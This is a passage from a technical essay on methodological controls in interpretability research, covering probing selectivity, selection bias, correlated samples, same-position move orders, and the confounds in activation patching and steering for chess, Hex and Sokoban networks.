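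Activations can sometimes contain the information needed to predict random labels, though. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), each distinct word received a random part of speech, and one probe predicted 74.48% of these labels correctly, only about 20 points below its accuracy on the real labels. It was the least selective probe in the comparison by Hewitt and Liang's measure, but another test in the same paper indicated that it was the most selective. The paper questions the assumption that activations can't contain the answers to a random task. A language model's activations usually reveal which word it has read, and in this task the word determines the label. Similarly, if activations identify a chess game, a probe could learn random labels assigned to whole games. Low selectivity is therefore a reason to be cautious about a probe, but it doesn't prove that the network lacks the information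 being probed for.

In *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, Lovering, Forde and colleagues (2022) adapted control tasks to AlphaZero's network for Hex, a game in which two players fill cells and each tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. Their probes looked for patterns such as the bridge, two pieces that can always connect because the opponent can block only one of the two cells between them. For the control, they rearranged the cells of every board in the same random way and trained probes on the network's activations for these scrambled boards. The scrambled boards contained the same information, but their patterns no longer meant anything in Hex. Probes on the normal boards did much better for patterns that could win immediately, and their advantage was slightly smaller for patterns that mattered only later.

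The scrambled boards also look unlike any the network was trained on, which may explain part of the gap. Another precaution in the same study addresses accumulated change more directly. The boards without the pattern had the same general make-up as those with it, but the pattern's pieces were placed elsewhere. The chess pairs lack this control, because the two lines can leave different numbers of pieces on the board.

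When researchers compare finished runs of different lengths, they also need a control for time. Suppose an agent's successful runs end around step 8 and its failed ones around step 20. A probe on the final activations could separate the two groups by detecting the step number. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* offers two controls for a similar problem. Its probes predict whether patching in a hidden state from a chain of reasoning will succeed, and states from early in the chain succeed more often than later ones.

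The first control gives all states at one position in the chain the same random label, so a probe can learn the labels only by identifying each state's position. The second shuffles the real labels among states at the same position. A probe trained on these can still learn that early states succeed more often, but not which of two states at the same position will succeed. Probes trained on the real, unshuffled labels beat the second control in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.284 AUC in a Llama model and 0.263 in a Qwen model, so they detect more than position. Comparing paired trajectories at equal depth removes position as a confound.

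A control with an untrained network measures how much a probe can extract just because the input passes through many layers. We could feed both lines of the knight puzzle to a copy of Leela with random weights. The missing knight would change its activations too, and a probe might use that change to separate the lines. Jenner and colleagues ran this control for their 3rd-move probe, and *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports it along with probes on the raw input. Because a network with random weights has no useful estimate of who is winning, the control can show that a probe relies on what is visible on the board, but not that it relies on value.

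### Positions the agent rarely reaches

Suppose White leaves the queen where Black can capture it without losing anything in return. A strong program seldom does this when it plays against itself, so its network has had little training on the positions that follow. The network's activations on those positions may be unusual for reasons unrelated to White's plan, and a direction that only tracks how unfamiliar a position is would separate the good line from the bad one.

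This is a risk whenever the rejected lines contain moves that the agent would hardly ever play. Poupart, whose rejected lines leave out the best moves, called for research into how the sampling method affects the results. It is also unclear how many moves the two lines should share before they diverge. As a precaution against unfamiliar positions, Schut and colleagues compared their prototypes with random positions from AlphaZero's games instead of human games, partly because such positions are closer to the network's training data. This precaution protects the teaching experiment, but not the rejected lines used to compute the vectors.

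One remedy is to start the rejected line with the network's second choice. A better one is to vary move quality and familiarity separately, using excellent moves that are rare and bad moves that are common. For example, when the best move is a queen sacrifice that forces a win, the *chosen* line leads to an unfamiliar position. If the vector still identifies that line as chosen, it doesn't represent only unfamiliarity.

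### Whose preference do the labels record?

Search can find things that the network misses. For example, the search may reject a line because it loses a piece on the 15th move, while the network rates the position two moves into that line as highly as the position two moves into the chosen line. If the activations then show no meaningful difference, that is not evidence for or against planning in the network, because the label came from a calculation the network never made. If a probe does separate the lines, it may rely on something incidental, such as where a bishop stands.

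Lovering and colleagues observed such a gap during training. They built Hex positions in which the player wins only by using a certain pattern correctly, and AlphaZero with its search began to pass these tests before the network alone did. Training moves the network's policy towards the search results, so the gap should narrow, but it can remain for individual positions.

Researchers can address this by labeling every pair twice, once by the search and once by the network's own policy, and examining the pairs where the labels disagree separately. If the activation difference in those pairs follows the search's label, the network detects something in the later positions that it didn't use when choosing a line. If the difference follows the network's label, it could reflect either a plan or a mistaken evaluation. Poupart's labels came from the network's outputs without a tree search, which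 avoids the mismatch, but measuring the mismatch requires comparing both kinds of label.

Choosing examples by their outcome creates another problem. Jenner and colleagues kept only puzzles that Leela solves, and they had to, because in an unsolved puzzle there is little reason to expect the best line in its activations. But suppose there are 1,000 puzzles, and that in 400 of them the 3rd move is the one that usually follows this type of 1st move. A network that relies entirely on familiar patterns might solve 90% of these 400 and 10% of the other 600:

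| Puzzles | 3rd move is the usual one | 3rd move is unusual | Share with the usual move |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 400 | 600 | 40% |
| Solved | 360 | 60 | 86% |
| Unsolved | 40 | 540 | 7% |

A probe that always predicts the usual third move would be right on 40% of all the puzzles and 86% of those that pass the filter, so it would seem to detect a plan even in a network that has none.

To check for this, one can run the probe on puzzles the network gets wrong, where the invented probe would score only 7%. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek did something similar with their forgotten puzzles and could still read the 3rd move in up to 79% of them. That is evidence against the extreme version in the table, but it doesn't fully remove the problem, because they selected those puzzles too, by requiring that an intermediate layer rank the right move first.

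### Two hundred pairs from twenty games

Pairs from the same game often share an opening, a pawn structure and sometimes an imminent threat. If *n* pairs come in groups of *m* from the same game, and *r* is the correlation between the results within a game, they contain about as much information as

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1) · r)

independent pairs. With 200 pairs, ten from each of 20 games, and r = 0.5, this gives 200/5.5, or about 36. Suppose a classifier sorts 60% of them correctly. If we treat all 200 as independent, the standard error is 3.5 percentage points and the result lies almost three standard errors above chance. With 36, the standard error is 8.1 points and the result could easily be luck.

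The preprint by Schut and colleagues lists 3,974 positions from 1,308 games, about three per game. With the same correlation, these would provide as much information as roughly 2,000 independent positions. The correlation is a guess, but the true value could be estimated from the data.

Shared games also weaken the separation between training and test data. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* removed duplicate positions, then split the rest at random. For its continuous concepts, it used 100,000 training positions from 100,000 games, or about one per game on average. Many test positions will therefore come from a game that also supplied a training position, although the two may be dozens of moves apart. Assigning each game entirely to the training or test data avoids this overlap. A researcher can also resample whole games instead of individual pairs to get a realistic margin of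 error.

More games do not help if the result is peculiar to one network. *Which Rollout Taught It That?* (2026) tries to trace a behaviour learned through reinforcement learning to the individual rollouts that produced it. It warns that a confidence interval computed from a single batch of rollouts misses the variation between fresh batches from the same model and the variation between separate training runs. Either kind of variation was large enough to reverse the paper's conclusion. For a claim about how a type of network plans, the number of independently trained networks therefore matters as well as the number of games. The Sokoban researchers found similar channels in five networks, whereas the main results for paired lines in chess each come from a single network.

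### Two move orders, one board

White can open a chess game by moving a pawn to d4 and then, after Black moves a knight to f6, another pawn to c4. White can also play the two pawn moves in the opposite order, with the same reply from Black. The two trajectories differ at the first move but reach the same board at depth 3, with Black to move.

A network that receives only the current position must compute identical activations for the two, so δ_3 = 0. This is a useful test of the software, since any other result means there is an error. A difference between such a network's activations depends only on the two current positions, so it can reflect a plan the agent had at the branch point only if the network works that plan out again from the new board.

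The usual version of Leela also receives the previous seven boards. The boards at depths 1 and 2 differ between the two move orders. If both games then continue with the same moves, the last differing board drops out of the input at depth 10. From depth 3 to depth 9, the entire activation difference comes from the history. Comparing the size of this difference with that for ordinary pairs at the same depth would show how much history contributes, but nobody has published this measurement for chess pairs.

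Jenner and colleagues tried replacing Leela's history with zeros, with copies of the current board, and with an invented sequence of legal positions. Leela's output usually changed little, but in some positions it changed a lot, for reasons they couldn't determine. This was one reason they trained the network to work without a history.

The rest of the input has to match too. Leela's input also includes castling rights and a count of moves since the last capture or pawn move. Suppose White moves a pawn to d4 and a knight to f3, in either order, and Black makes the same knight move in between. The pieces end up on the same squares, but the count is 2 if the pawn moved first and 0 if the knight did.

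Same-state pairs are more useful with recurrent networks and language models. Two copies can face the same board with different internal states, as in the Sokoban agent's runs with and without thinking time. The difference between those states, δ_t, may only reflect how each copy got there. To separate memory from planning, a researcher could let both copies continue. If a deterministic network acts differently from identical boards, the cause must be its internal state. The researcher could then test which part of δ_t predicts the later moves, and whether that part also predicts them for copies that arrived by the same route.

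Whose turn it is also complicates the comparison, because AlphaZero's activations alternate between the two players' points of view. Suppose the chosen line is worth 0.6 to White and the rejected line 0.2. A vector that measures the moving player's prospects scores them 0.6 and 0.2 when White is to move, but −0.6 and −0.2 one move later, which reverses their order. The method of Schut and colleagues excludes this vector if the chosen line must score higher at *every* depth. It doesn't exclude the vector if the constraint applies only at every second position, as it does for concepts that matter to one player. The stricter version isn't complete protection, because a network may also represent White's prospects in a way that doesn't depend on whose turn it is.

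### When an edit changes the choice

All these controls can show what a difference contains, but they can't show that the agent uses it. Some language models, for example, hold information about a coming rhyme at the line break without using it there. The behavioural tests of Lovering and colleagues come closer to testing use, because the network wins only if it responds correctly to the pattern on the board. But a network could pass all these tests by blocking whatever chain the opponent was about to complete. Lovering and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that they didn't test whether failing to recognise a pattern causes the network to misplay it.

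Editing activations directly tests whether the agent uses them, but value, meaning how good the position is, remains a confound. In the altered chess puzzles, the winning move no longer works. Activations copied from such a board may encode specifically that the rook can't give mate on h4, or only that the attack is failing. Either could make Leela abandon the sacrifice. A control would copy activations from a board where the sacrifice fails just as badly for a reason unrelated to the rook. If patching h4 from that board has the same effect, the effect isn't specific to the rook move.

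The edited state may also be one the network never produces on its own. Suppose the altered puzzle has an extra pawn on h6, and we copy only the activation on h4 into the original run. The network then represents a blocked file on h4 but an empty square on h6. No real position produces this combination, and later layers may process it in ways they never do in normal games.

Here is a minimal case. Two numbers, x_1 and x_2, both equal 1 whenever the file is open and 0 whenever it is blocked. A later unit computes

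ReLU(x_1 − x_2)

On every real board the two numbers are equal, so the unit outputs zero and never affects play. If we patch only x_2 with its value from a blocked file, the state becomes (1, 0) and the unit's output jumps to 1. If this changes the move, we would conclude that the network relies on x_2, when we have actually switched on a connection that is normally idle. We could also make the opposite error. If another unit outputs the larger of the two numbers, the same patch leaves its output at 1, and we would wrongly conclude that the network doesn't use the information.

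Patching both numbers gives (0, 0), which a real board can produce, and both errors disappear. Replacing every copy of a fact at once therefore helps, provided we know where the copies are. As another check, we can copy activations from a different board on which the fact is the *same*, as in the maze experiment, where the cheese stayed in place and the walls changed. If that alone disrupts play, mixing two boards is itself disruptive. But this check wouldn't reveal the idle unit, because x_1 and x_2 would still match.

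A researcher could also measure the distance from each patched state to the nearest state that a real board produces, and compare it with the usual distance between neighbouring real states. Jenner and colleagues didn't measure this distance, but they did compare their patches with patches on other squares, which shows that the effect depends on which square is patched.

Steering carries the same risk, to a degree that depends on how strongly the experimenter steers. In their preprint, Schut and colleagues amplify a concept in AlphaZero's activations and compare the result with play without amplification. This comparison doesn't show whether an equally large change in another direction would have had the same effect. The usual control, a random vector of equal length, has a weakness. AlphaZero's games use only about half of the possible directions at layer 19, so on average about half of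 a random vector's squared length lies in directions that real activations never take. Such a vector may fail to change the move because those directions don't affect later layers, or it may damage play because the resulting state is so unnatural. The difference between the activations of two rejected lines would make a fairer comparison, because it comes from real positions and can be scaled to the same length as the concept vector.
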